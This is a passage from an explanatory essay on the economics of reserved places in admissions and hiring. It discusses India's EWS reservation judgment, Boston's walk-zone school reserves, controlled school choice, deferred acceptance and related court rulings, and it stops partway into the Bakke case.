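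Justice Dinesh Maheshwari, in the main majority opinion, called the exclusion "inevitable". In passages quoted in *Market Design for Social Justice* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2022), he reasoned that a reservation can benefit its target group only by excluding others, and that including the listed groups would give "extra or excessive advantage" to people who already had their own reservations. Justice Trivedi argued that the constitution does not require the state to treat unequals equally, and that the general-category poor could form a class of their own. Under the rule in *Indra Sawhney*, reservations should not exceed half of the places. The newspaper The Hindu reports that Maheshwari called this rule "not inflexible" and held that it covered only the older reservations.

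The dissenters were Justice Bhat and Chief Justice Lalit, who had both written opinions in *Saurav Yadav*. Bhat objected that the amendment defined the group by poverty and then excluded many of the poorest people because of their caste. He denied that including them would give them a double benefit, since the older reservations were compensation for social stigma rather than "a free pass" and did nothing about poverty as such. He said the exclusion confined members of the listed groups to their own quotas and denied them "the chance of mobility" to a reservation based on deprivation alone. He thought it "delusional", in the words of the Supreme Court Observer's *EWS Reservation Judgment*, to suppose that caste-based reservations left these groups better placed than the poor of the forward castes. He also feared that going beyond the 50% limit would lead to further breaches.

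According to Verdictum's *No Double Benefits*, Bhat accepted reservations based on economic criteria alone for access to education but not for public employment, where he thought the purpose of reservation was to give communities representation. Sönmez and Ünver's statement that all five judges accepted reservations based on economic criteria alone is therefore too broad.

### Removing the exclusion

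Sönmez and Ünver focus on Maheshwari's claim that the exclusion was unavoidable. If poor members of the listed groups could also take EWS places, the set-asides would overlap, and the order of filling them would start to matter. The authority would still fill the open places first. It could then fill the EWS places before the other set-aside places, fill them after, or fill all the set-aside places together by the same kind of matching as in the meritorious horizontal rule.

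The differences appear in an example where one Scheduled Caste place and one EWS place remain after the open places are filled. Let p and q be poor Scheduled Caste applicants, r a Scheduled Caste applicant who is not poor, and g a poor applicant from the general category. Each column of the table lists a different set of three applicants, from highest to lowest score.

| | p, r, g | p, g, r | p, q, g |
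|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion kept | p and g | p and g | p and g |
| Exclusion removed, EWS place filled last | p and g | p and g | p and q |
| Exclusion removed, EWS place filled first | p and r | p and r | p and q |
| Exclusion removed, both filled together | p and r | p and g | p and q |

All three ways of removing the exclusion meet the Supreme Court's requirements for set-asides, so those requirements no longer determine a single rule. Sönmez and Ünver connect each way to a different aim.

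*Filling the EWS places last* changes the present outcome as little as possible. Members of the listed groups compete for an EWS place only after missing the places set aside for their own group. The selection changes only if one of these applicants outscores somebody who now holds an EWS place, as q outscores g.

*Filling EWS places before caste-based ones* protects the caste-based places, because a poor Scheduled Caste applicant who can win an EWS place takes it and leaves her group's place to another member, just as she does when she wins an open place. Sönmez and Ünver prove that no other rule has this property and also meets the Court's requirements. But the income limit is 800,000 rupees a year, and by one estimate from 2019 about 98% of Indians fall below it. If everybody qualified, EWS places filled straight after the open ones would be additional open places, and the EWS quota would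 in effect disappear.

Of all the rules that meet the Court's requirements, *filling them together* produces the selection with the highest scores, one that merit-dominates every other rule's selection. In the table, it always takes the two best applicants.

Sönmez and Ünver conclude that the majority's technical argument is false. They concede that the argument would be correct if the EWS places were filled first, because the listed groups would then gain a good deal at the expense of the general-category poor. But they argue that if the EWS places were filled last, most would still go to people outside the listed groups.

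Sönmez and Ünver's theorem shows that only lower scorers would lose places, but it does not show how few would, and evidence they cite suggests that there could be many. They quote an article from the news site The Print reporting that in the quota's first two years the EWS cut-off was lower than the one for the Other Backward Classes. Wherever that was so, rejected applicants from those classes who scored between the two cut-offs would take EWS places if the exclusion were removed, since nearly all of them would meet the income test. The majority was wrong to call the exclusion a logical necessity, but it may have been right that the quota would do much less for the general-category poor without the exclusion.

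Neither opinion discussed the order of filling the places. Sönmez and Ünver think the majority's concerns fit filling the EWS places last, and that Bhat's remark about mobility fits filling them first. The second reading is plausible, but Bhat would have struck down the new clauses entirely, so he didn't need to choose an order.

If parliament opened the EWS quota to everyone below the income limit without fixing the order in which places are filled, officials could choose an order that favoured particular groups. To help the Other Backward Classes, for example, they could fill the Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe places first, then the EWS places, and then those for the Other Backward Classes. Poor members of the Other Backward Classes could then win EWS places without using up their own group's places, an advantage that poor members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes would not have.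 Sönmez and Ünver pointed out this loophole before the judgment, including in an article in The Hindu written with the economist Ashwini Deshpande and published a week before the Court ruled.

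## How many protected applicants a fair rule admits

Comparing applicants in pairs can show that an authority turned away the wrong person, but it doesn't determine how many members of a protected group should get in. In the four-place example, the over-and-above procedure admits three members of group A and the minimum guarantee admits two, and neither causes justified envy. Boston's school admissions had a much larger difference of this kind for more than a decade before anyone explained it.

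### Boston's walk zones

Boston stopped using race to assign pupils to schools in 1999. Some residents then wanted children to attend the nearest school, while others wanted families to keep their choice of schools. As a compromise, the school committee gave children from the area around each school, the *walk zone*, priority for half of its places and left the other half open. The reserve was for neighbourhood children of any background, so the case is evidence about how reserves work, not about how well they help disadvantaged groups. A regional planning council even argued that favouring neighbourhood children would harm Black and Hispanic pupils, who relied more on schools further away.

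In *Reserve Design*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) explain the arithmetic with a school that has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of them from the walk zone. A lottery number replaces the merit score. With no reserve and a lottery that mixes the two groups evenly, the school admits 50 children from each.

Boston filled the reserved places first. Under that order, the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers take the reserved places. The best 50 children from outside the zone all have better numbers than the other 50 walk-zone children, so they take every open place. The school admits the same children as it would without a reserve. If it filled the open places first, 25 children from each group would take those, and the next 50 walk-zone children would take the reserved places, so the school would admit 75 walk-zone children instead of 50.

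Neither order causes justified envy. A walk-zone child rejected under Boston's order has a worse lottery number than every admitted child, so she has no justified claim to any of their seats.

Dur and colleagues then reran the assignments for 2009 to 2012, using the choices families had submitted. The table gives the percentage of applicants who got a school in their own walk zone. The percentages are low partly because some applicants, about a quarter in the youngest grade, got no school in this round.

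| | Age four | Age five | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 46.2 | 47.2 | 39.1 |
| Half reserved, reserved places first | 46.6 | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| Half reserved, open places first | 54.8 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| All places reserved | 57.4 | 56.5 | 44.5 |

Among the 8,333 four-year-old applicants, abolishing the reserve would have changed the result for 3%, while extending it to every place would have changed it for 19%. With half the places reserved, filling the open places first instead of last puts 691 more of these children in walk-zone schools, about three-quarters of the difference between reserving no places and reserving all of them.

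The walk-zone children who compete for open places under Boston's order are at a disadvantage because they have the worst lottery numbers in their group and because there are fewer of them. A separate lottery for the open places would remove the disadvantage in lottery numbers, but it raises the four-year-olds' figure only from 46.6% to 48.4%.

If Boston had filled the open places first, it could have got roughly its actual results by reserving 5 to 10% of places. Dur and colleagues therefore call its system "closer to a 10-90 compromise" than to an even split. This comparison treats the open-first order as neutral. If the committee meant to guarantee walk-zone children at least half of the places, the system worked, because about half of the children at popular schools came from the walk zone. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the policy document,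 which made half of the places "subject to walk zone preference" but did not specify whether a neighbourhood child with a good lottery number should use up one of them.

Dur and colleagues prove that when a school adds a reserved place, or moves one later in the order in which it fills places, the number it admits from the reserved group stays the same or rises. The group's total across a city can still fall, because a change at one school affects who applies to the others. If every school reserves places for the same group, each such change can lower that total by at most one.

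### Strict and flexible limits

Boston's reserve was flexible, since other children could take the reserved places if too few from the walk zone applied. Some American school districts have instead set a strict *floor* and *ceiling*, the lowest and highest numbers of pupils from a group that a school may take. Jefferson County in Kentucky, for example, required elementary schools to draw between 15% and 50% of their pupils from the area where most of the intended beneficiaries lived.

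A strict ceiling can leave places empty even when families want them. Hafalir and colleagues mention a parent in Louisville who sued the school district and complained of "plenty of empty seats". A ceiling also doesn't guarantee a mixed school. A school with 100 places and a ceiling of 50 white pupils complies if it enrols 50 white pupils and nobody else. An Indian set-aside without de-reservation has the same effect as a strict ceiling on everyone outside the reserved group.

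One might excuse any waste or envy that the limits make unavoidable. *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2011) defines a pupil's complaint as valid only if the authority could satisfy it while still giving everyone a school and respecting every floor and ceiling. Even under this definition, every permitted assignment may leave somebody with a valid complaint.

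A small example has two pupils from the same protected group and three schools. School x must take at least one member of the group, but both pupils like it least. Schools y and z have one place each. Pupil 1 prefers y to z and pupil 2 prefers z to y, but y ranks pupil 2 higher and z ranks pupil 1 higher.

| Pupil 1 gets | Pupil 2 gets | Valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| x | z | Pupil 1 prefers z and ranks above pupil 2 there |
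| x | y | Pupil 2 prefers z, which has an empty place |
| y | x | Pupil 2 prefers y and ranks above pupil 1 there |
| z | x | Pupil 1 prefers y, which has an empty place |
| x | x | Either pupil could move to an empty place |

The table covers every assignment that meets the floor, so fairness and non-wastefulness are incompatible in this example. Allowing complaints only between members of the same group would not remove the conflict, because both pupils are in the same group. The conflict depends on the schools ranking the pupils differently. If both schools ranked pupil 1 higher, she could go to y, and pupil 2 would go to x with no valid complaint.

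Under a flexible floor, x would give members of the group priority until it had one, but it could not force anyone to attend. Pupil 1 would get y and pupil 2 would get z, their first choices, and x would have nobody from the group. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a fair and non-wasteful assignment always exists under flexible limits. The published version, *School choice with controlled choice constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2014), also contrasts these with strict limits, under which the authority has to accept a weaker standard.

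That weaker standard lets a pupil claim an empty place only if her move causes no envy within her group. In the example, pupil 1 could go to x and pupil 2 to y, even though pupil 2 prefers z, whose place is empty.

Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, recommend flexible limits to policymakers who are not "overly paternalistic", but accept that these limits may not produce the intended mix. A legislature that wants x to be integrated, whatever the pupils prefer, does not get that from a flexible floor.

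### Caps that hurt the minority

A strict cap on majority pupils can also harm the minority pupils it is meant to help. Kojima (2012) proved in *School choice* that in some cases such a cap makes every minority pupil worse off under any method that avoids waste and justified envy.

Che and colleagues retell an example in which school a has two places and school b has one. Pupils 1 and 2, from the majority, prefer school a, and pupil 3, from the minority, prefers school b. Without a cap on majority pupils, all three get their first choice. If school a may take only one majority pupil, it turns pupil 2 away. She applies to school b, where she ranks above pupil 3, so pupil 3 has to go to school a. School a is now mixed, but pupils 2 and 3 both get their second choice.

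Hafalir and colleagues propose replacing the cap with a reserve of the same size, which is filled first. School a then reserves one place for a minority pupil. Pupil 3 doesn't apply there, so a majority pupil can have it, and everyone gets their first choice again. Hafalir and colleagues prove that switching from caps to the matching reserves makes no pupil worse off. In their simulations, the switch made up to 30% of minority pupils and 50% of majority pupils better off.

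The two policies differ only when a school has more reserved places than minority pupils who want to attend. Liu (2021) finds in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* that they produce identical assignments if there are enough schools, or if the market meets a condition called effective competition. The simulated gains are therefore a poor guide to what a very large school system would gain by switching.

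Reserves can still produce worse results than having no policy. In another example from Hafalir and colleagues, three schools have one place each, and all rank pupils 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Pupil | Choices in order | No reserve | Place at a reserved | Every place reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, majority | a, c, b | a | c | b |
| 2, minority | c, a, b | c | a | c |
| 3, minority | a, b, c | b | b | a |

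When only school a reserves its place, pupil 3 displaces pupil 1 there. Pupil 1 then takes the place at c from pupil 2, who takes the place at a from pupil 3. The number of minority pupils at school a rises from zero to one, which would look like a success if we counted only that school's minority pupils, but pupil 2 has lost her first choice and pupil 3 has gained nothing.

Such cases were rare in the simulations, where about 50 times as many minority pupils gained from reserves as lost. Hafalir and colleagues also offer a safeguard. No minority pupil can end up worse off if every school reserves at least as many places as it would have given to minority pupils without the policy. The last column of the table shows an example. A district can use past admissions to estimate how many places each school would need to reserve.

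### Three ways to choose among fair rules

Several rules can avoid justified envy, so economists have looked for a further principle to choose between them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Grigoryan propose departing from the ranking as little as possible while meeting the targets. When there are no ceilings, the rule they recommend fills the reserved places first, as a minimum guarantee does, according to Hu and Zhang (2025) in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*.

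In the four-place example, over-and-above leaves three pairs in which a rejected applicant outscores a selected one, while the minimum guarantee leaves none. But this is enough to decide for the minimum guarantee only if the target is two members of group A in total. If the legislature wanted two places in addition to those the group wins on score, the minimum guarantee misses the target. Boston's processing order would also have satisfied the principle if the target was for half of the children to come from the walk zone.

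Hu and Zhang propose that applicants should be able to check their results. Chinese cities reserve half or more of the places at sought-after high schools for pupils from particular middle schools. A pupil should be able to use her score and the published cut-offs for each kind of place to confirm that she got into the best school she could reach and holds the right kind of place there.

Some cities used a three-stage rule that fills open places first, then reserved places, and then treats any leftover reserved places as open and fills those. Under this rule, a pupil can get a reserved place while one classmate with a higher score and another with a lower score get open ones, which pupils took for a mistake. In 2022, Shenzhen replaced the rule with a system that allocates reserved places at all schools before open ones, but this system gives pupils a reason to misreport their preferences.

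The same pattern appears in the earlier seven-place example from India when the authority fills the converted place last, although that method did better when judged by merit domination.

Hu and Zhang prove that essentially two choice rules pass their verifiability test. One fills the reserved places first. The other fills the open places first and uses as few reserved places as possible. Hu and Zhang prefer the second, partly because it leaves the reserved places to the pupils who most need them. Verifiability alone doesn't settle the processing order, which was what mattered in Boston.

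### Starting from a stated goal

Another approach is to have the authority specify the mix of people it wants. In *Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026), the authority ranks the possible groups by their composition. It then goes down the list of applicants by score and admits each one if doing so still allows it to end up with one of its most preferred groups. Under certain conditions on the authority's preference, this is the only rule that wastes no places, achieves the best available composition and avoids envy that the preference does not justify.

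Suppose there are two places and four applicants, ranked from best to worst. The first is both poor and from a minority, the second is neither, the third is poor, and the fourth is from a minority. An authority that strictly prefers having a second poor student takes the first and third applicants. If it considers the first applicant enough to represent both groups, it takes the top two. The dispute over whether one person may count towards two guarantees becomes an explicit question about which pair the authority prefers.

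In *Diversity as Majorization* (2026), the same three economists treat a target composition as the goal. If the target for nine places is three people each from low-, middle- and high-income families, a group with one, four and four becomes more diverse when a low-income person replaces a middle-income person. The economists derive floors and ceilings from the target, and any selection other than the one these produce is less diverse or loses by merit domination. Exceeding the target counts against a group as much as falling short. With a target of one half, giving 75 of 100 places to walk-zone children would be a worse result than giving them 50, even if all 75 had the best lottery numbers.

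Çelebi (2024) proves in *Diversity Preferences and Affirmative Action* that when diversity goals are set for one characteristic at a time, a dominant group can greatly increase its share while the selection still looks perfectly diverse. For example, 50 white men and 50 Black women meet a target of half women and half Black people, but the selection includes no white women or Black men.

Indian set-asides don't fit the goal-based approach. Suppose there is one open place and one reserved for group A, and the authority fills the open place first.

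| Applicants and scores | Open place | Reserved place | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with 90, B with 80, A with 70 | A with 90 | A with 70 | B with 80 |
| B with 80, A with 75, A with 70 | B with 80 | A with 75 | A with 70 |

In both cases the authority could select two members of A or one from each group. If it prefers two members of A, it should reject the applicant from B in the second case too. If it doesn't, it should admit the applicant from B in the first case, because she has the higher score. No preference over group composition explains both selections. The Indian explanation is that the applicant with 90 won her place on score, so she doesn't count against the reservation. A set-aside specifies how members of a group may win places, and the number admitted depends on how well they score.

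### Whether a consistent preference could produce the rule

Çelebi's test is more permissive. A rule passes if some consistent preference over scores and group membership, combined in any way, could lead an authority to make the same selections. If the rule selects one set of people when another was available, the authority is taken to prefer the first set. The rule fails if these preferences form a cycle, so that the authority prefers X to Y and also, directly or through other comparisons, Y to X. Because the rule is public, an analyst can run the test before anyone applies.

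The rule that India used from 1995 to 2020 fails. The earlier example with five applicants for three places produces a cycle if cw, the woman from group c, ranks above cm, the man from that group.

| Applicants, best score first | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| gm1, gm2, cw, cm, gw | gm1, cw, gw | gm2, cm |
| gm1, cw, cm, gw | gm1, cw, cm | gw |

When gm2 applies, cw is outside the top two, so the women's open place goes to gw, the general-category woman, and cw takes the set-aside place. When gm2 doesn't apply, cw ranks second and wins an open place on score, which meets the guarantee for women, and the set-aside place goes to cm. Whether gw or cm gets in therefore depends on whether gm2 applies, even though he is rejected when he does. The authority would have to prefer gw to cm in the first case and cm to gw in the second, although gm1 and cw are selected in both. Under the two-step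 rule, gm1, cw and cm get in both times.

Brazil's five pools pass the test, but only with a preference that sometimes ranks an applicant lower for having an extra privilege. Çelebi describes Aygün and Bó's replacement as the only rule that a preference without this fault can produce. This can be true only if the quotas are taken as given, because selecting by score alone also never penalises an applicant for a privilege.

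Knowing that a rule passes the test is little help in predicting how many protected applicants it admits. Çelebi proves that a rule passes if it fills places one at a time in a fixed order, with a fixed ranking for each place. Boston's rule therefore passes under either of its possible processing orders.

A narrower version of the test does choose between them. Suppose the authority adds one value for the scores of the people selected to another for the number from each group. Çelebi shows that only one processing order is then possible. That order fills the reserved places first, which fits an authority that attaches a large value to each member of the group until the reserve is full, and none after that. Filling the open places first doesn't fit, because in the two-place table the choice between B with 80 and A with 70 depends on the score of the other person selected. Whether a legislature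 should add up values in this way is a political question, and the court in *Indra Sawhney* answered it differently.

### Leaving the number to legislators

A defender of pairwise tests can reply that legislators should decide how many members of a group get in, and courts should only check the procedure. This division is reasonable in principle, because judges who review one rejection have no obvious standard for saying that 75 neighbourhood children are too many or 50 too few.

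In Boston, though, the elected committee chose one half without knowing what effect it would have. The processing order, which nobody had debated, cancelled most of it. This oversight is not unusual. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020), a study of 1,013 people, found that people tend to ignore processing order and so confuse a minimum guarantee with an over-and-above reserve. It also found that this confusion can lead people to support policies that serve their own interests poorly.

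The mayor called in 2012 for more children to attend schools near home, and the economists' findings then reached his advisory committee. School officials recommended a compromise order that would fill half of the reserved places, then the open places, then the remaining reserved places. In the simulations, this gave 50.7% of the four-year-olds a walk-zone school, midway between the two simpler orders. Neighbourhood advocates argued that only a change in the order would honour the 1999 policy. Some supporters of school choice wanted to keep both the 50-50 split and the existing order. Dur and colleagues observed in their 2013 paper that the split made these supporters appear to be conceding something when they were not.

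The advisory committee recommended keeping the existing order. The superintendent overruled it in March 2013 and proposed abolishing walk-zone priority, arguing that people believed in an advantage that hardly existed. The district agreed and also adopted a new system that limited families mostly to schools near their homes.

Once the officials understood the processing order, they made the decision themselves, as they should according to the reply. But choosing a percentage was not enough. A legislature also has to specify whether group members who would have been admitted anyway count towards the reserved places, and a court can then check whether the authority followed that instruction. If the law doesn't specify this, whoever sets the processing order also decides how many group members are admitted. In India, the Supreme Court set the order in *Indra Sawhney*.

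## Fair choice rules when applicants rank several institutions

Even if a legislature sets the processing order for one institution, applicants may still have justified complaints, because many of them apply to several institutions. Each institution can choose only among its own applicants.

Suppose South College has one open place, and North College has one open place and one reserved for group A. Both colleges fill open places first and rank the applicants in the order b1, a1, b2, a2, where a1 and a2 belong to group A. South is the first choice of b1 and a1, and North is the first choice of b2 and a2. If all four apply to their first choices and the colleges' decisions are final, South admits b1, and North gives its open place to b2 and its reserved place to a2. Each college has chosen fairly among its own applicants, but a1 has no place even though she ranks above both people North admitted.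 She would have got in by applying to North first, so she also has a reason to misstate her preferences.

### Stability and deferred acceptance

Economists test the allocation as a whole for *stability*. When applicants care only about which institution they attend, a stable allocation meets three conditions:

- Nobody holds a place she would rather give up.
- Each institution's choice rule, applied to the people it has, would keep all of them.
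- If an applicant prefers an institution to her present place, its choice rule would not select her from a pool made up of her and the people it already has.

The full definition extends the last condition to several applicants moving at once. The allocation above is unstable because North would choose a1 and a2 from among a1, b2 and a2.

*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, avoids this by keeping every acceptance provisional:

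1. Each applicant applies to the institution she ranks first.
2. Each institution applies its choice rule to the new applicants together with anyone it already holds. It holds the people selected and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next institution on her list, and step 2 repeats. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the places become final.

| Round | New applications | South holds | North holds | Rejected |
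|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 and a1 to South, b2 and a2 to North | b1 | b2 (open), a2 (set-aside) | a1 |
| 2 | a1 to North | b1 | a1 (open), a2 (set-aside) | b2 |
| 3 | b2 to South | b1 | a1 (open), a2 (set-aside) | b2 |

In the second round, a1 takes North's open place from b2, who is not eligible for North's other place. The result is stable because, although a1 would still prefer South and b2 would prefer any place to none, neither college's rule would select them over the applicants it has admitted.

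### Why a rejection has to stay justified

Under deferred acceptance, an applicant never returns to an institution that has rejected her. This works only if later applications can't make the institution want to admit her after all. The substitutes condition guarantees that they can't. For any set of applicants B and any two applicants i and j outside it, the condition requires that if j is not in C(B + j), the set chosen from B + j, then j is not in C(B + i + j). Equivalently, an applicant selected from a large pool is still selected when rivals leave it. If, in addition, the number of people selected never falls when someone joins the pool, no applicant can gain by misreporting her ranking of institutions. The over-and-above rule has both properties.

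Jawaharlal Nehru University's rule violates the substitutes condition. Its threshold for the Other Backward Classes (OBC) moved with the score of the last person admitted to an original open place, and OBC places that no eligible applicant took became open. Aygün and Turhan show the violation in an example with three places: one open, one for Scheduled Castes and one for the OBC. In it, the OBC threshold is 20 marks below the score of the last open admission.

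| Applicant and score | If the applicant on 40 stays away | If the applicant on 40 applies |
|---|---|---|
| General category, 40 | | open place |
| Scheduled Caste, 30 | open place | Scheduled Caste place |
| General category, 20 | rejected | converted OBC place |
| OBC, 10 | OBC place | rejected |

When the applicant who scored 40 applies, the threshold rises from 10 to 20. This disqualifies the OBC applicant, and her place becomes open. The applicant who scored 20 therefore gets in only if a stronger rival applies.

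Suppose the places are assigned by deferred acceptance and the applicant on 40 first tries another university. In the first round, Jawaharlal Nehru University holds the applicants on 30 and 10 and rejects the one on 20. The applicant on 40 then loses his first choice and applies to Jawaharlal Nehru, which now chooses among the applicants on 40, 30 and 10. The OBC applicant, who scored 10, is below the new threshold, so her place becomes open, but she still wins it because nobody else is left to compete for it. The applicant on 20 has therefore lost an open place to someone with a lower score. Calling him back might not solve the problem, because by then he may hold a place at a college that rejected somebody else to admit him.

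The university's procedure fails the substitutes condition because it combines a moving threshold with conversion. A moving threshold without conversion would satisfy the condition, as would conversion with a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 10, the OBC applicant gets her place whether or not the applicant scoring 40 applies. If it is 15, the place becomes open in both cases. Aygün and Turhan prove that all the fixed-minimum rules they consider work with deferred acceptance, wherever the converted places come in the processing order. This result is a better economic argument for the *Indiresan* ruling than their impossibility theorem.

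India's engineering colleges have used deferred acceptance since 2015 and rerun it for all the colleges each time they convert empty OBC places. *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* (Aygün and Turhan, 2020) reports that authorities elsewhere filled converted places in extra rounds, months after the main one. These delays prolonged applicants' uncertainty and could give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

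When a choice rule fails the substitutes condition, a stable allocation may not exist. In an example from Aygün and Turhan, college X has two places, one guaranteed to a woman and one to a disabled person, and uses one-to-all counting. College Y has one place and no guarantees. The applicants, from highest score to lowest, are a man, a disabled woman, a woman without a disability and a disabled man. The last two want only X. The first man prefers X to Y, and the disabled woman prefers Y to X.

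- If the disabled woman is at Y, X needs both of the last two applicants to meet its guarantees. The first man can't get into X, so he takes Y's place from her.
- She then goes to X, where she meets both guarantees by herself. This makes room for the first man, who leaves Y for X.
- Y's place is now empty, so she goes back to it, and X again needs the last two applicants.

Every other allocation also gives somebody a reason to move. The hierarchical rule avoids this problem when the groups are nested.

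### When the kind of place matters to applicants

Indian application forms ask applicants to rank only institutions. The authorities assume that a member of a listed group does not mind whether she gets an open or a reserved place at the same institution. Aygün and Turhan doubt this, because some people attach a stigma to reserved places. They cite Véronique Gille's finding that OBC members from subcastes with higher standing in their village were less likely to apply for reservations than equally wealthy members of lower-standing subcastes. They also cite a survey at one technical institute, where 21% of students from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes found their fellow students hostile, while no general-category students did.

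This evidence is indirect, because Gille studied whether people use reservations at all, and the survey figures don't separate students in reserved places from members of the same groups in open ones. Applicants also have reasons to prefer a reserved place, since some scholarships and fee waivers go only to people who hold one.

If applicants care which kind of place they get, the forms can give them a reason to hide their group. Suppose an applicant ranks college a above college b. If she declares her group, the authority considers her for an open place at a, a reserved place at a, an open place at b and a reserved place at b, in that order. She may prefer an open place at b to a reserved one at a, but she can't say so on the form. She can act on that preference only by hiding her group, which makes her ineligible for the reserved places at both colleges. Aygün and Turhan would let applicants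 rank each combination of institution and kind of place.

### Stable allocations with justified envy

Theorists have used "stability" and "no justified envy" almost as synonyms. *Stability vs. no justified envy* (Romm, Roth and Shorrer, 2024) generalises the definition of envy to more complicated settings, including those where a match has terms attached, such as the kind of place an applicant receives. It shows that a stable allocation may then contain justified envy.

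Aygün and Turhan prove that neither property implies the other, using an institution with one open place and one place reserved for a group. Applicants i and j both belong to the group, and i scores higher. The institution first gives the open place to the highest scorer willing to take it, then fills the reserved place.

In their example of a stable allocation with envy, applicant i prefers the set-aside place but would accept the open one, while applicant j will accept only the set-aside place. The institution gives i the open place and j the set-aside place. If i also asks for the set-aside place, the choice rule still gives her the open one, so the allocation is stable. But her envy is justified, because she prefers j's place, is eligible for it and has a higher score than he does.

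An allocation can also be unstable without justified envy. Suppose i holds the set-aside place she wanted, the open place is empty, and j would like it. He has no justified envy because i, the only person with a place, outscores him. The allocation is unstable because the institution's rule would give him the empty place.

Romm and colleagues found that deferred acceptance avoids both faults when the choice rules satisfy the substitutes condition. Aygün and Turhan proved a similar result for India, using a version of deferred acceptance in which people apply for one kind of place at a time. If each kind of place is filled by the hierarchical rule, this version is the only mechanism that is stable, gives nobody a reason to misreport and eliminates justified envy. Their definition of envy is as lenient as the test for Brazil, since selecting a lower scorer is always acceptable if she has an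 extra trait.

Deferred acceptance would have removed the envy in the stable allocation by giving i the set-aside place. But j refuses the open place, so he would have got nothing, and one person would have been admitted instead of two. If j refuses the open place because he can't afford to attend without the scholarship attached to the set-aside one, the scholarship goes to i, who would have come without it.

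The group can also lose a place when j would accept either kind. Suppose a general-category applicant, g, scores below i but above j. If the institution ignores preferences over kinds of place, i takes the open place, j takes the set-aside one and g is rejected. If i may choose the set-aside place, g gets the open one and j is rejected. The over-and-above principle is meant to prevent a group from using up its set-aside places on members who don't need them, but in this case i prefers the set-aside place.

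### The place a high scorer leaves behind

India's Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over the national civil service examination. The 2005 examination filled 457 posts in 21 services: 242 open posts, 117 for the OBC, 66 for Scheduled Castes and 32 for Scheduled Tribes. Thirty-two candidates from these groups, 31 of them OBC, qualified for open posts without using any concession.

For most of the 32 candidates, an open post meant a less attractive service. An OBC candidate ranked 64th wanted the Indian Administrative Service, but higher scorers had taken all its open posts, so the candidate could get an open post only in the police service. The administrative service still had posts reserved for OBC candidates. A rule amended in December 2004 allowed the government to move such candidates to reserved posts if this got them a service they preferred, and 27 of the 32 moved. An OBC candidate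 ranked 21st did not need to move, because that rank was high enough for an open post in the administrative service.

The recruiting commission held back 32 posts until it knew which high scorers would leave open posts. Twenty-seven did, so it recommended 27 general-category candidates from its waiting list to fill those posts. The other five stayed, so it recommended five more OBC candidates for reserved posts.

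OBC candidates on the waiting list objected. If all 32 high scorers had counted as holders of open posts, the listed groups would have had 247 posts instead of 220. The objectors did not mind a high scorer taking a post in a better service, but they wanted the reserved candidate who lost that post to get the open one the high scorer left behind. A tribunal largely agreed with them, and in March 2008 the Madras High Court struck down the amended rule. In *Union of India v. Ramesh Ram & Ors* (2009), three judges of the Supreme Court of India referred the appeal to a larger bench. They asked, among other things, whether a candidate who uses reserved status to get a better service has in effect used a concession.

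In *Union Of India vs Ramesh Ram & Ors* (2010), five judges upheld the rule that high scorers from reserved groups may choose a reserved post. Those who do so count towards their group's reservation, and the open posts they leave go to the general category. Chief Justice Balakrishnan called it "anomalous" that a lower-ranked OBC candidate could otherwise get a better service than a higher-ranked one who had qualified for an open post. This objection to justified envy is convincing. Justice Datta allowed a similar choice in the 2025 case about clerical posts in Rajasthan.

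Balakrishnan's reason for giving the vacated posts to the general category is weaker. He feared that giving them to the listed groups could push reservations above half of all posts. Adding 27 posts to the 215 reserved ones would raise the share from 47% to 53%. But if all 32 high scorers had stayed in open posts, the listed groups would lawfully have held 54%, because posts won on score don't count towards the limit. A 1996 judgment on medical colleges had counted such candidates as open admissions. Balakrishnan said it didn't apply to this case because everyone admitted to a medical college receives the same benefit. But that judgment was also about letting high scorers choose a better college.

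A better argument against the exchange is that it could give an open post to someone who scored below the open cut-off while a higher-scoring general-category candidate got no post. The same argument counts against restricting the vacated posts to the general category, because an OBC candidate who had just missed the open cut-off without using a concession would have had the best claim to a vacated post based on score.

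Deferred acceptance would have avoided the question of who gets the vacated post. If it treats each service as a separate institution, the candidate ranked 64th applies for an open post in the administrative service, is rejected, and then gets an OBC post there. That candidate never holds the police post, which goes to the highest scorer who applies for it, regardless of group. Many of the objectors would probably still have lost, because each high scorer who takes a reserved post leaves one fewer for others. Whether this violates the over-and-above principle depends on whether the principle applies to each service or to the examination as a whole, because the candidate ranked 64th needed a reserved post to enter the administrative service but not to enter the civil service.

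## What courts in the United States and the European Union test instead

When Indian judges decided which place a high scorer should take, they could assume that the state may reserve posts for backward classes. In the United States and the European Union, a rejected applicant usually challenges the reservation itself. A law that reserves a place for one race or sex makes everyone else ineligible for it, so they cannot have justified envy even if they scored higher. American and European judges ask whether the law may exclude them.

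Both kinds of challenge occur in India and in Europe. Indian judges have also ruled on whether a reservation could exist, as they did for the Economically Weaker Sections, and some European claimants object only to how an authority applied a preference.

### Racial reservations in American admissions

In the early 1970s, the medical school of the University of California at Davis had 100 places a year and reserved 16 for disadvantaged minority applicants. Justice Powell described the procedure in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978, reproduced on FindLaw). Ordinary applicants needed a grade average of at least 2.5 out of 4. Members of the admissions committee each rated those they interviewed out of 100, and the school added up the ratings. Applicants for the reserved places did not need the minimum average and were not compared with ordinary applicants. A separate committee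 rated them and recommended the best until 16 had been admitted.

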